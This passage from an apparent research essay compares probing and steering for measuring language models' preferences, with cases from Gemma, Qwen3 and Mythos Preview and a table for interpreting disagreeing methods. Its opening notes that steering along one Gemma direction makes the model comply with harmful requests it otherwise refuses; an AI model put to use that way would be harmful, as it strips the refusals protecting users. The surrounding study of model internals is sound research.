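It is also unclear what the direction in Gemma represents. It distinguishes true statements from false ones, and steering along it can make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It might represent how good something is in general, as the researchers suggest, but it could also represent something like approval to go ahead.

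A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a representation has no effect. In Gemma, steering worked best at an earlier layer than the one where the probe predicted best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. An experimenter who steers only with the best-predicting probe could therefore miss a real effect.

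### Steering a single feature

To find out which feature a preference tracks, the experimenter has to steer the representation of a particular feature, because a direction that represents overall preference doesn't reveal this. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) comes close. The researchers found a direction that separates short-term from long-term answers, and adding or subtracting it changed Qwen3's choices on new questions of the same type. But because the direction came from the answers, steering may have made the model more likely to give answers that sound long-term without changing how much it values the future.

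The component in Mythos Preview would be a good candidate for a similar test. An experimenter could suppress it while the model reads a complex task and see whether the task's win rate falls. The experimenter should also ask the model to summarise the task and rate its difficulty, to check that it still understands the task. If the win rate fell but the summary and rating stayed the same, this would be good evidence that the component affects preference. Anthropic's ablations changed the tasks themselves, so agreement between the two tests would be particularly informative.

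### What to conclude when methods disagree

When two methods give different results, one of them may be faulty, they may be asking different questions, or the system may not have a single preference for them to measure. These explanations predict different results when the experimenter improves the comparison:

| Explanation | What to try | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One method is faulty | Correct the suspected fault, for example by running more trials or using another scorer | The methods agree more closely |
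| The methods ask different questions | Use the same options, the same stakes and the same person's point of view | The methods agree more closely |
| There is no single preference | Do both | The disagreement remains and keeps the same direction |

The written-answer method in *STONIC* was probably faulty, since the scorers disagreed so much about what the answers expressed. Many of the gaps between principles and choices seem more likely to come from asking different questions. For instance, GPT-4.1's views about people in general were not direct statements of what Kate would want.

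The gambles are the best candidate for a case where the models have no single preference. Both methods used the same options, the disagreements mostly went in one direction, and noise can't explain them. However, this conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, and nobody has yet ruled out that the models recognised a famous experiment.

Two methods that rank options differently may still show that a model's preferences track the same feature. To check this with the gambles, an experimenter could raise the chance of winning from 20% to 30% and keep the payoff the same. If the model then chooses the gamble more often and also prices it higher, both methods show that it favours a higher chance of winning, and they differ only in how much weight that feature gets. If only the choices change, the experimenter should report that the model's choices track the chance of winning but its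 prices do not.
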